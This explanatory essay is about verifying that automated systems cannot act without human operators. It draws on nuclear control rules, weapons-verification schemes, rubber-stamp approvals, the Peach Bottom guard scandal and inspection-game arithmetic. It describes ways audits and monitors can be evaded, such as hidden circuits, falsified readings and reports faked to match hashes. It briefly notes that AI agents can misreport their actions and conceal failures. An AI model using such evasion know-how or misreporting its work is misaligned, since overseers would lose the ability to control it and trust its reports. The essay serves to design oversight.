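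Suppose a system makes one serious error in every 1,000 outputs, and an overseer spends 30 seconds checking each output. Testing the overseer on 20 errors at that rate would take about 167 hours. Raising the rate to one error in every 20 outputs would shorten the test to less than three and a half hours, but the overseer would soon realise that errors were common and look harder.

An employer could avoid much of this cost by planting the 20 errors in several months of ordinary work, as airports do with pictures of weapons. But if the overseer missed a planted error, somebody would have to withdraw it before it did harm. That is easy enough when a job application waits overnight for a decision, but much harder when the system acts within seconds.

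## Checking that machines cannot act without the human operator

An exam can show that an operator would make the right decision, but not that the plant would wait for it. If the control software can open a valve by itself, the operator's skill matters only if he notices in time to interfere. A company that says its operators are "in control" of the valve could mean any of three things:

- The human can act. He can open the valve even if the automation does nothing.
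- The human can stop the machine. If the automation starts to open the valve, he can interrupt it.
- The machine cannot act alone. The valve stays shut until he commands it to open.

The difference shows up in the wiring. Take a valve that opens when current reaches its motor:

| Claim | Wiring that makes it true | Test | What the test leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The human can act | A hand switch alongside the computer's switch, so that either one completes the circuit | Disconnect the computer and have the operator open the valve | The computer may open it too |
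| The human can stop the machine | A switch in the computer's circuit that stays closed until the operator opens it | Have the computer start opening the valve and the operator interrupt it | The valve opens whenever the operator does nothing |
| The machine cannot act alone | A switch in the only circuit that springs open unless the operator holds it closed | Have the computer command the valve while nobody holds the switch | There may be a second circuit |

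Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person a "gate" if the process can produce nothing without that person. They point out that a widely used scale of automation hides this distinction. Levels five and six are adjacent, but at level five the computer acts only if a human approves, while at level six it acts unless a human vetoes the action within a limited time. If the operator falls asleep, the level-five machine stops and the level-six machine carries on.

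A machine may need its operator for some actions but not for others. In an example from Baum and Laux, a car prompts its driver to confirm each lane change, selects its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for the driver to intervene. An inspector therefore has to check each action separately.

### Why the negative claim is hardest to prove

Inspectors cannot prove that a machine never acts alone, however many demonstrations they watch, because it might do so in conditions that nobody has tried. It is easier to prove that an operator can open a valve or stop a pump, since one successful demonstration is enough, at least for that day.

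The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the agency's reviews of digital control systems, accepts that nobody can fully test such systems unless they are fairly simple. To rule out hidden defects by testing alone, a company has to try every combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the program's logic and every change between operating modes. A controller with only 40 on/off inputs has about 1.1 trillion input combinations. At 1,000 tests a second, trying each combination once would take about 35 years, without testing the possible sequences.

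The NRC is mainly worried about unintentional design errors. A hidden defect can start equipment without anyone commanding it, sometimes only when a particular set of signals arrives. The agency expects operators to notice, because instruments on the equipment normally show that it has moved. But it warns that if a system starts only partly and falsely indicates success, operators may take longer to resolve the problem than if nothing had started. A deliberately hidden function would be even harder to find, because its designer could also falsify the instrument readings.

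Arms inspection has been easier when inspectors could measure something physical. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they could tell missile types apart by the neutrons each type gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that there is no comparable test for AI and that research into the inner workings of neural networks does not yet give conclusive evidence.

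### Manual and backup controls at nuclear plants

American nuclear rules focus on ensuring that a human can act when the automation fails. A 1971 engineering standard, which the NRC's predecessor included in its guidance, requires that operators be able to start every protective action by hand, such as shutting down the reactor. No single failure may prevent them from doing so, and the manual controls must depend on as little equipment as possible.

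Software makes this harder. Four identical safety channels protect a plant well against a broken part, because the other three still work, but one programming error can disable all four if they run the same program. In *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Veil (2023) sent the NRC's reactor staff the agency's current policy, which therefore requires displays and manual controls in the main control room that the same fault is unlikely to disable. They must cover the most important safety functions, such as stopping the nuclear reaction and cooling the core.

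The NRC's guidance suggests connecting these controls downstream of any equipment that the fault could affect. Suppose a button sends a message to the plant's computer, which then opens a valve. If the computer freezes, that button won't work, but a button wired into the circuit between the computer and the valve can still open it. An inspector cannot tell the two buttons apart by looking at the control panel.

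Plants also have diverse backups, which are separate systems that do the same job in a different way. NRC rules require equipment to deal with a reactor that fails to shut down when it should. A company may count this equipment as protection against a software fault if the same fault would not also disable it. The guidance also mentions a watchdog timer, which does not depend on the main software and can put equipment into a safe state.

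The policy lets a company propose an alternative to hard-wired manual controls if the plant would be equally safe. That is reasonable for safety, but it makes an auditor's job harder, because tracing a wire is much easier than establishing what a program will do.

None of these rules prevents the machine from acting alone. An automation limit at a reactor would have to let the machine perform an emergency shutdown by itself, since operators may be too slow, while reserving other actions, such as raising the power, for people. Auditors could use the NRC's methods for checking independence, but they would have to look for extra routes to the equipment, while the NRC mostly checks that enough routes survive a failure.

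### Tracing the path from command to actuation

A law might allow only a person to connect a power station's generator to the grid. The generator is connected by a large circuit breaker, which closes when current reaches a coil. Auditors should start at the coil and work backwards, listing everything that could send current to it. If they start at the operator's button, they will find the route the company wants them to find and could miss others.

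The inspector first compares the drawings with the installed plant. He opens the cabinets, follows the wires and looks for anything the drawings leave out, such as a second control panel, a wireless modem or a socket for a maintenance laptop. A drawing may show a whole computer as a single box, without showing what goes on inside. A laptop that can reprogram both the controller and its backup could make both operate incorrectly. In its guidance, the NRC warns against sharing such maintenance tools between systems that are supposed to be independent.

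Next the auditor checks the manual switch and any interlock, a device that physically prevents an action until some condition is met. An interlock might, for example, require the operator to turn a key, and break the circuit when he removes it. The auditor removes the key and measures whether current can still reach the coil. He also looks for signs that staff have defeated the interlock, such as a bypass wire or a spare key left permanently in the lock. He must also check how staff set any protective key switch in daily use. In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders tampered with safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant after someone had left such a switch in the position that allowed reprogramming.

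If the company wants an AI system to analyse the plant's data without controlling anything, it can send the data through a one-way link, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter only at the plant's end and a receiver only at the other. Nothing can travel back over the link, whatever the software at either end does. The NRC accepts this kind of hardware as a way to keep intruders out of safety systems. But the AI's recommendations can still reach the plant if the operator reads them on a second screen and types them in, so the link only prevents the AI from closing the breaker by itself.

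If the breaker's controller runs software, the auditor can compare the hash of the installed program with that of the version he has reviewed. A hash is a short code calculated from a file with a standard formula, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor has to read the controller's memory with his own equipment, because a malicious program could report the approved hash if the controller did the calculation. He also has to read the settings, which the controller may store separately. Even then, a match proves only that the installed program is the one he reviewed, and he may have missed a hidden function in his review.

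Finally, the inspector runs two tests. He disconnects the automation and asks the operator to close the breaker, to check whether the human can act without it. He then reconnects the automation, takes away the operator's key and feeds the controller the signals that would normally lead it to close the breaker. If the breaker closes, the company's claim is false. If it stays open, the test shows only that the signals he tried don't close it without the key.

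A physical barrier makes the audit far simpler. If current can reach the coil only through a contact that somebody has to hold closed, the auditor needs to confirm only that there is no other circuit and that a person, not a motor or a strap, is holding the contact. He doesn't need to understand the software. A legislature that wants a checkable automation limit would do well to require such a contact while the plant is still being designed. The drawback is that the plant must wait for the person every time.

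### What inspectors have time to check

The closest equivalent to such an audit at American reactors is probably the NRC's cybersecurity inspection, which checks how companies protect their digital systems. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) judged the programme fundamentally robust, but also shows that its coverage is thin. Two inspectors, helped by contractors, each spend about 35 hours at a plant and examine a sample of its systems. The NRC has 24 qualified inspectors, eight of whom have less than a year's experience. In 2026 it began inspecting each plant every three years instead of every two, and cut the number of contractors on each team from two to one.

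Inspectors found 339 deficiencies between January 2022 and September 2025, involving 73 of the 147 protective measures in the industry's standard plan. Some companies blamed unclear guidance, and the auditors saw inspectors and plant staff disagree about how to judge particular measures. The deficiencies suggest that a plant's protections often differ in some detail from what its plan requires, but they are not evidence that machines were bypassing operators.

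The timetable would be a serious weakness if a company were cheating. About eight weeks before the visit, inspectors ask for details of the systems they have chosen to sample. Companies need this time to gather documents, but a dishonest one could use it to remove a bypass wire, then put the wire back after the inspectors left. Seals on the cabinets and a second, unannounced visit would help, but any audit of this kind goes out of date as soon as somebody loads new software.

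### A sealed record of every attack

Checking that a machine cannot act without its operator would be hardest for weapons inspectors, because armies would be reluctant to show anyone their software. Many armed drones have a remote human operator who chooses the target, but a software change might let the same drones choose their own targets.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, concluded that inspectors could not realistically prove that a weapon had no autonomous mode. They proposed checking after each attack that a person had controlled it. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, explained this approach by arguing that a ban on autonomous weapons as such may be impractical to verify, but that it may be practical to verify a rule requiring an accountable human to decide on each use of force.

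Their scheme would work as follows:

1. The operator's console records what he saw, the commands he gave and a video of his hands on the controls. It also records codes identifying him and the responsible commander. The codes might be stored on physical keys, without which the weapon would not work.
2. The state keeps the part of this record that runs from just before the choice of target to the command to attack.
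3. A "glass box" on the console stores a hash of that record together with the time of the command. The name is a play on "black box", because the design of its hardware and software would be public.
4. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon. This box also stores the time at which the weapon fired and a hash of the weapon's own data.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically check that the boxes work and copy their contents.
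6. If somebody later suspects that the weapon acted by itself, the state hands over the original record. The organisation calculates its hash again and compares the result with its copy.

The state gives away very little in the meantime, because nobody can work out the video or the tactics from the hash. A spy who stole the organisation's whole database would get only meaningless codes and timestamps. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), the physicist Richard Garwin suggested in 1990 that NATO and the Soviet Union use this kind of commitment to a secret to declare their conventional forces in Europe.

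Suppose a drone fires at 14:03:09 and its operator approves the attack only at 14:03:12. To make the attack look lawful, the state changes the approval time in its own record to 14:03:07.

A toy hash shows how the organisation would notice the change. The hash multiplies the first digit of the time by one, the second by two and so on, then adds up the results. The true time, 140312, gives 38, and the glass box stores this number. The altered time, 140307, gives 63. When the state hands over its record, the organisation calculates 63, finds 38 in its files and knows that somebody has changed the record.

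A forger could defeat this toy hash by changing the time to 14:02:31, which also gives 38. A real hash covers the whole record, including the video, and a common type has about 10^77 possible values, so a forger could not expect to find a match by trial and error.

In this case the time stamps would also expose the state. The console's box records the command at 14:03:12, but the weapon's box records the shot at 14:03:09, so the command could not have caused the shot. This comparison requires accurate clocks, because a lawful attack could look like a violation if the weapon's clock were four seconds slow.

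### What the sealed record cannot show

A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the glass box stored the hash, but the record could have been false from the start. For example, a state could film an actor at the console while software sent the real commands. Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and claim only that the evidence would be hard to forge. Weapons that the state never registered would also have no glass box.

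The record also cannot show whether the operator understood what he was doing. The video might show him looking at a target and pressing a button, but he may simply have approved the computer's suggestion. Gubrud and Altmann wanted a strict standard that would require commanders to hold fire unless they had enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's own assessment. The record could help enforce this standard in clear cases, for example if it showed that the picture had been on the screen for only two seconds.

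*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) defends the scheme against an American AI commission's claim that arms control for AI weapons is "currently technically unverifiable". Altmann agrees that inspectors cannot confirm in advance that a weapon is unable to attack by itself, because armed forces would see an inspection of their software as far too intrusive and could load a different version soon afterwards. But armed forces already routinely record remote-controlled attacks, so the boxes and hashes would add little to the cost.

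The 2024 version adds that the treaty organisation could choose attacks to investigate at random as well as in response to suspicions. It would wait until the information no longer mattered to the fighting, which would take some months but probably not much more than a year. A drone that destroys itself in its attack would first send its data to the control station, which would calculate both hashes. Altmann admits that researchers still need to systematically study ways of cheating and that nobody has yet developed and tested the whole system. Altmann thinks the main obstacle is a lack of political will.

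Altmann seems to underestimate the difficulty of getting records from a state that has broken the rules. Such a state will not want to hand over the proof, and could say that it lost the record in the fighting. A treaty would have to treat a missing record as a violation, or at least as grounds for an inspection, and some of the states accused would be innocent.

Hardware on AI chips might offer another check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that devices designed to verify how data centres use their chips could perhaps be adapted for drones. If the devices only verified use and did not restrict it, a state could switch off the verification and break its promise at any moment, but the other side would know and could respond in kind.

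The glass boxes might work better at a power station than on a battlefield. A breaker stays in one place, away from combat, and an inspector can visit it. If the box on the breaker recorded 412 closings in a year and the box on the operator's console recorded 409 commands, the company would have to explain the other three closings. The method suits actions that a person takes a few times a day. It would be little use for a valve that software adjusts every second, because no operator could command each movement.

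### Forensic checks after an attack

The sealed records require the cooperation of the suspected state. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, looks for evidence that others can gather without it. Arms control has traditionally monitored weapons production, which works for nuclear bombs because they require rare materials and large facilities. It works badly for autonomous weapons, since even hobbyists have built paintball guns that aim and fire by themselves. Kallenborn therefore proposes studying how weapons behave in combat and what remains of them afterwards.

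People take about a fifth of a second to respond even to a simple signal they are expecting, and the radio link adds more delay, so a drone that switches to a new target faster than that is probably not waiting for a person. People are also unlikely to be steering hundreds of drones individually. The drones could be following routes programmed beforehand, which worries arms controllers much less, so investigators would look for signs that the swarm was adapting to events. Altmann suggests similar warning signs, including a swarm that splits into more independent groups than any plausible number of operators could handle.

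A cheater can easily hide how fast a drone reacts by programming it to wait a second or two before it attacks. But speed is one of the main reasons for wanting an autonomous weapon, so the check would still remove part of the benefit of cheating.

Wreckage may provide firmer evidence, and there should be plenty to examine, since Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones. If a recovered drone has no way to receive commands, Kallenborn considers that strong evidence that it operated autonomously. A missing radio receiver would not be enough to show this, because some drones receive commands through a long optical fibre. The absence of a specialised AI chip is strong evidence that the drone could not attack by itself. The presence of a receiver or an AI chip is much weaker evidence. For example, a remotely controlled drone might use the chip to steady its aim after a person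 has chosen the target.

Kallenborn acknowledges that forensics has limits, since military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and investigators often have no known example to compare them with. Intercepted orders and a country's military doctrine could add to the evidence. Together, this evidence would probably be enough to expose a state that used autonomous weapons widely and carelessly. It is much less likely to show whether somebody pressed the button in a single attack when the receiver worked and the chip was present.

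### Operators who approve everything

Sometimes a human operator approves each action without providing a meaningful check. Bollinger and colleagues cite documented cases in which officers approved targets proposed by an AI system in as little as twenty seconds each. The officers mainly confirmed one demographic characteristic of the target, without examining or understanding how the system had classified the person. A wiring audit would have shown that the system required human approval, and a glass box would have stored a valid record of each approval, so neither would have revealed the problem.

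Baum and Laux's distinction explains how this can happen. If the system needs a signature, the person who signs is a gate, however routine signing has become, but he may not be overseeing anything. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) concludes that a gate people pass routinely provides no oversight.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that companies use the phrase "human in the loop" much as polluters use green labels. The law can encourage this. Some rights under the European Union's data protection regulation apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company may avoid them by adding a person. Wilson and colleagues would ask what that person can see, when they can step in, and whether stepping in has any effect.

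They also cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was better than the people, adding people made the results worse. This is a serious objection to human approval as a way of improving decisions. It matters less if the purpose of an automation limit is to let people refuse to carry out an AI system's requests, because the operator then has to recognise a request he ought to refuse but does not have to be better than the machine at routine decisions.

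An operator often sees only what the system shows him. Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI agents can give misleading accounts of their actions, including reports that conceal failures, and that a person needs an independent view of what the agents are doing. Like an inspector, the operator needs instruments whose readings the system cannot alter. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that, because developers train AI systems partly on human responses, careless approvals could reinforce errors that a careful person would have caught.

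*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways to make approval more than a formality. The operator can record his own judgement before he sees the machine's recommendation, and give a reason whether he agrees or disagrees with it. Managers can limit his workload. Auditors can sample the cases in which he agreed and look for rubber-stamping.

Auditors can sometimes show by arithmetic alone that an operator approved requests without reading them properly. If he approves 1,000 requests in an eight-hour shift and each takes two minutes to read properly, he had time to read at most 240 of them, so he approved at least 760 without a proper reading. Managers at one nuclear plant used the same method to show that a schedule of rounds was impossible.

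The number of refusals is harder to interpret. An operator who never refuses may be careless, or the system may never have given him a reason to refuse, and the auditor may need to plant errors to find out which. A company that knows auditors count refusals could tell its operators to reject a few requests a day. The auditor can check for this by comparing the rejected requests with the approved ones. If the rejected ones were no worse, the operators were probably refusing only to appear careful.

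## Companies that inspect themselves

In self-inspection, the inspected party, or someone it pays, carries out the check. Auditors often work for the company they are auditing or depend on it for their next contract. The makers of electronic truck logs certify their own devices, and after 2028 American nuclear plants will run the mock attacks that test their own guards. Self-inspection can be open and lawful, and anyone who reads the result can find out who produced it.

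Regulatory capture occurs when officials at a supposedly independent agency gradually come to put the industry's interests ahead of the public's, perhaps without noticing. An agency can delegate checks to companies without being captured if it repeats some of them and punishes false reports. Capture can also occur at an agency that sends its own inspectors to every site, and those inspectors can still find nothing. Rotating resident inspectors between plants is a remedy for capture, but it doesn't make companies' reports on themselves more reliable.

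### Why regulators delegate

When the NRC receives a report of wrongdoing or danger at a plant, which it calls an allegation, it often asks the plant's owner to investigate. NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024) explains why. The owner is responsible for running the plant safely, and it can act quickly because it has ready access to the staff, equipment and records. The owner's answer also gives the agency an idea of how well the owner handles its employees' concerns.

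Delegation also saves money. In 2007 the NRC's north-eastern regional office alone held about 350 meetings to decide how to handle allegations, and one of its inspectors said that the agency could not afford to check companies' answers routinely. Company supervisors, unlike NRC inspectors, are at the plant on every shift. Companies sometimes find their own violations, as Seabrook's owner did with its false logs.

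All this assumes that the company wants to know the answer and will pass it on.

### The guards at Peach Bottom

Twenty years after the NRC shut down Peach Bottom because its operators were sleeping, some of the plant's guards were sleeping too. Exelon owned the plant by then, and a contractor called Wackenhut supplied the guards. In February 2007 a guard named Kerry Beal noticed colleagues asleep in the "ready room", where guards not on patrol could read or eat but had to be ready to respond to an attack. On March 12 he filmed five of them with his phone.

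Later that month John Jasinski, a former Wackenhut security manager, wrote to the plant's resident inspectors on behalf of some of the guards. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, he wrote that guards napped for 10 to 15 minutes or more between radio checks, woke to answer them and went back to sleep. Some guards had to wake their colleagues to answer. Night inspections and staff surveys had failed to expose this, so he suggested covert methods, including cameras in the guard towers and the ready room. He asked the NRC not to contact him or tell Exelon about the letter.

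Officials at the regional office met on March 29 and April 11 and saw no immediate safety issue. The NRC had looked into earlier complaints about the plant's guards and substantiated none of them. One engineer also thought Jasinski had contradicted himself by writing that guards had seen others asleep in the towers and that the sleepers lay out of sight. Both statements could have been true on different nights. Nobody asked Jasinski, who later told the Inspector General that he could have named guards who would confirm his account.

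On April 30 the regional office asked Exelon to investigate. Its request mentioned sleeping in the towers "and other areas" but left out the staging area and the guards who woke one another. The same day, four NRC inspectors began a week-long security inspection at the plant. Two of them knew about the allegation, according to the NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008), and the team toured three towers. But nobody had told the team to look for sleeping guards, and it reported none.

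Exelon replied on May 30 that its investigators could not substantiate the claims. They had interviewed five managers and nine guards, but nobody from the team Beal had filmed, because it was off duty. They had never visited the ready room. Exelon also listed its precautions, which included random radio checks, two visits by a supervisor each shift and an order for guards to get up and walk around about every 15 minutes.

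The NRC inspector who reviewed this answer doubted that the supervisors' visits would catch anyone asleep, since guards in the towers would know someone was coming. He thought random radio checks were the only feasible way to do it. According to Jasinski, the guards were already defeating radio checks by waking one another. The inspector called the plant, learned that the random checks covered everyone on duty, and was satisfied. The NRC closed the case as unsubstantiated on August 22.

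By then Beal had filmed sleeping guards on three more days and told a supervisor about the videos. Two supervisors responded by telling him to stop bringing cameras into the plant. On September 10 a reporter from WCBS, a New York television station, told the NRC that he had a video of inattentive guards. The reporter gave fewer details than Jasinski had, but the regional office met that day and treated the matter as potentially serious. The resident inspectors began making unannounced checks by day and night, and found nobody asleep.

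A special inspection team then confirmed that the videos showed ten inattentive guards, all from the same team. According to the inspection report that the NRC (2008) sent to the Senate, supervisors had not caught them because nobody could enter the locked ready room unannounced and a filing cabinet blocked its only window. The room was also dim, noisy and badly ventilated. In April the plant's managers had turned down a $150,000 renovation. Seven of the filmed guards spoke to the inspectors, and all seven denied having been inattentive.

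Jasinski blamed overtime, but he seems to have been wrong. None of the ten had worked more than 57 hours in the week of a filmed lapse, and the limit was 72. Time sheets could have revealed the overtime at Peach Bottom in 1987, but in 2007 they would have supported Exelon.

The NRC concluded that the sleeping had not seriously weakened the plant's security. The guards in the ready room were a reserve, and others would have met an attacker first. In January 2009 the agency proposed to fine Exelon $65,000, crediting the company with prompt and thorough corrections. Exelon had by then replaced Wackenhut with its own guards at all ten of its nuclear plants, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC responds to plant security violations*. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained in *With Small Fine, NRC Doesn't Rise To Hold EXELON Accountable* that the fine probably did not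 even cover the cost of the NRC's investigation.

### The NRC's defence and its reforms

The Inspector General found that the regional office had treated two similar allegations inconsistently and had ignored the NRC's own guidance against referring complaints about a company's managers to that company. Jasinski had written that Exelon's managers knew about the sleeping and that guards feared retaliation. The office's only attempt to verify Exelon's answer was one telephone call.

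The NRC (2008) said publicly that the early information had been "insufficient to validate" the claims. Its review team accepted that staff should have examined Exelon's answer about its managers more thoroughly, but doubted that this would have exposed the guards. A regional director made the same point to the Inspector General, noting that the guards kept denying everything to the special inspectors. The team also objected to covert methods on legal and safety grounds, since an inspector who startled an armed guard could get hurt.

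The denials suggest that more interviews would have achieved little, but they are not a reason to avoid cameras. A visible camera in the ready room would not have endangered anyone. The plant later installed cameras there, according to TMIA's *Agency missed sleeping guards*.

At a public meeting, the NRC (2009) said that under its reforms, staff would contact people who made allegations even if they had asked not to be contacted, and would independently verify parts of a company's answer. Companies would have to explain how they had chosen whom to interview. *Management of Allegations* (NRC, 2010) added this guidance to the agency's permanent rules. The 2024 version also requires managers to tell both resident and visiting inspectors about open allegations, which would have helped the four inspectors who arrived on April 30.

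The NRC still asks companies to investigate allegations "whenever possible and appropriate". POGO had wanted the opposite policy, with as few referrals as possible.

There is weak evidence of capture at Peach Bottom. One NRC manager who approved of Exelon's answer had been a resident inspector at another Exelon plant, and said he did not question a company's integrity without reason. The regional office also responded much faster to a television station than to a former security manager. But a shortage of inspectors and a history of unproven complaints could explain most of this, and the Inspector General did not accuse anyone of protecting Exelon.

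The NRC could have done more to avoid the suspicion. Brian (2007), in *POGO letter to NRC Chairman Klein regarding security at Peach Bottom*, urged the agency to keep the regional office and the resident inspectors out of the inquiry because their conduct was in question. Instead, regional staff led the special inspection, and the region's deputy head oversaw the review of what the region had done wrong. The people who wrote that review had not handled the allegation, but it was still partly a self-inspection, and its findings were less critical of the regional office than the Inspector General's.

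### The Gujarat trial

One scandal can't show how much self-inspection usually distorts reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured the distortion in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The rules barred audit firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the factories chose and paid the auditors, often at a price below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably made the numbers up.

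The two-year trial covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- They had technical agencies repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
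- In the second year, they linked auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported that a factory was within the limit. A suspicious number of readings fell just below it, where they were less likely to attract attention. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to file such a false report. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they too were less likely to file false reports under the new one, so the money and the repeat checks had apparently made the same people more honest.

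The factories' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the usual variation between readings. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. They also warned that the results might not apply to other industries or countries. India has since adopted part of the package nationally. Its 2025 rules require environmental auditors to be assigned at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

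### Auditing staff the same way

Random assignment and central payment would be easy to copy. A regulator could charge every power company a fee, pay staffing auditors from the pooled money and draw lots to decide who audits which plant. Makers of truck logs could pay for independent tests in the same way.

The repeat checks are harder to copy for staffing. A dirty chimney is usually still dirty two weeks later, so a second reading can expose a false first one. But if a guard was asleep on Tuesday night, a second auditor who finds him awake two weeks later learns almost nothing about Tuesday. The auditor would need lasting evidence, such as camera footage of the same hour, held by someone other than the company.

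Repeat visits can still expose an auditor whose reports are too favorable overall. Suppose an auditor visits 200 posts and reports that all were filled, when one post in ten is usually empty. If a second team makes 40 surprise visits to similar posts, it has a 98.5% chance of finding at least one empty post. One empty post would prove little, but four or five would make 200 perfect results very hard to believe. This works only if nobody warns the company about either set of visits.

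Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal in which the regulator secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it. For staffing, the regulator could ask a worker to stay away from an unimportant post during an audit, without telling the employer until afterwards. If the auditor recorded the post as filled, the regulator would have reason to question the audit.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

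Aviation regulators delegate even more. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do much of the certification work on Boeing's aircraft, partly because they know the designs better than FAA staff do. In October 2018 and March 2019, two 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading caused the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

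Boeing had made this software more powerful during development without key FAA engineers knowing, and had left it out of the pilots' manual. An inspector who relies on the manufacturer to list what a machine can do by itself may never test a function that overrides the crew.

The employees who certified Boeing's aircraft depended on Boeing for their careers, much as Gujarat's auditors depended on factories for their next contract. In a 2016 company survey, which congressional investigators later made public, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. In 2020, Congress responded to the 737 MAX crashes by giving the FAA more say over which employees certify aircraft and by forbidding managers to interfere with their work.

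The FAA also withdrew Boeing's authority to issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX jets, then partly restored it in September 2025. Boeing and the FAA then issued certificates in alternate weeks. If FAA inspectors found many more defects in their weeks than Boeing's staff found in theirs, that would suggest Boeing's staff were being lenient. But Boeing knows whose week it is and could take more care with the jets that the FAA will inspect.

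### Whistleblowers

Workers can report violations without waiting for an inspector, and they are there at night and know what is normal. Within a few months, Beal saw the sleeping that the NRC had missed in years of complaints and inspections. But Jasinski pointed out in the Washington Examiner's *Critics* (2007) that many other people could have reported it. At least two security supervisors had heard about the sleeping and taken no proper action. In April, Beal showed his video to a maintenance technician at a children's baseball game. The technician told his own supervisor, who replied that Beal should take it up with the security supervisors.

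Some of the guards kept quiet out of fear, and what happened to Beal can't have reassured them. When Exelon took over the guard force, it declined to hire him because he "did not meet the selection criteria", according to the Washington Examiner's *Peach Bottom whistle-blower fired*. POGO's *Whistleblower Demands NRC Commission Conducts Investigation of Security Violations* records that Beal blamed bad reports his supervisors had put in his file as retaliation. The NRC also seemed to be investigating him for filming inside the plant, according to Attkisson's *Asleep On The Job*. A rule against cameras at a nuclear plant is sensible, since videos of its defences could help an attacker, but it also makes it harder to expose guards who sleep on duty.

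People also stay silent when they are complicit. Jasinski wrote that guards who woke their colleagues for radio checks felt part of a cover-up, so reporting the sleepers would have meant reporting themselves. At Turkey Point in Florida, which Wackenhut also guarded, some guards acted as lookouts while others slept. Competition authorities deal with a similar problem by offering immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess. A regulator could make the same offer to the first worker who reports a false roster.

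In the United States, a nuclear worker who suffers retaliation can complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate him and pay his lost wages. He has only 180 days to file the complaint. If he also wants the NRC to investigate the retaliation, the agency has to give the employer his name.

Protecting a source's anonymity can also weaken a company's investigation. The NRC left details out of its request to Exelon partly to protect Jasinski, and one of Exelon's investigators later said that more detail might have led to a different approach. NRC staff are now supposed to avoid asking the company if they cannot give enough detail without exposing the source, so the agency's own inspectors have to look into the concern instead.

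Whistleblowers can also be mistaken or bear a grudge, so inspectors should use an allegation to decide where to look but not treat it as proof.

An employer that secretly replaces people with machines also removes potential witnesses. Suppose each worker who knows about a fraud has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one will report it that year is 87% with 40 such workers and 14% with three. The workers who lost their jobs know when the posts became empty, and they may be more willing to talk because they no longer fear dismissal. Jasinski had already left Wackenhut when he wrote his letter.

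## How often to inspect and how heavily to punish

A regulator can't count on a whistleblower, so it needs to inspect often enough to make cheating unprofitable even if everybody at the plant keeps quiet. A post staffed round the clock has 1,095 eight-hour shifts a year. The regulator can't afford to watch them all, so it has to decide how many to check and how much to fine a company for leaving one unstaffed.

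Mathematicians study this problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks on a party that would gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) dates the start of such work to about 1961, with studies of how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) points out that the problem differs from ordinary quality control because the violator has a strategy. An employer, for example, can leave a post empty on the night when a visit seems least likely.

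### The rate that makes cheating unprofitable

Suppose a company saves *b* dollars each time it leaves a post empty for a shift. If an inspector catches the company, it has to pay the wages after all and also loses *F*. The inspector visits any given shift with probability *q*. A visit exposes an empty post with probability *d*, which is less than one because, for example, an unqualified colleague may be sitting at the post. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) also allows for visits that fail to catch a violator.

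The inspector therefore catches the company with probability *qd*, and the company's average gain from an empty shift is:

(1 − *qd*) × *b* − *qd* × *F*

Cheating doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which is the case when:

*qd* ≥ *b* / (*b* + *F*)

Take a post that costs $2,000 a shift and a fine of $140,000, the amount the NRC proposed over missed fire watches at Browns Ferry. The right-hand side is 2,000/142,000, or about 1.4%. If a visit has a 50% chance of exposing an empty post, the inspector has to visit about 2.8% of shifts, or 31 a year. Other fines would require very different rates:

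| Loss if caught (*F*) | Share of shifts to inspect | Visits a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,250,000 | 0.3% | 4 |
| $140,000 | 2.8% | 31 |
| $65,000 | 6% | 66 |
| $10,000 | 33% | 365 |
| $2,000 | 100% | 1,095 |
| $1,000 | 133% | Impossible |

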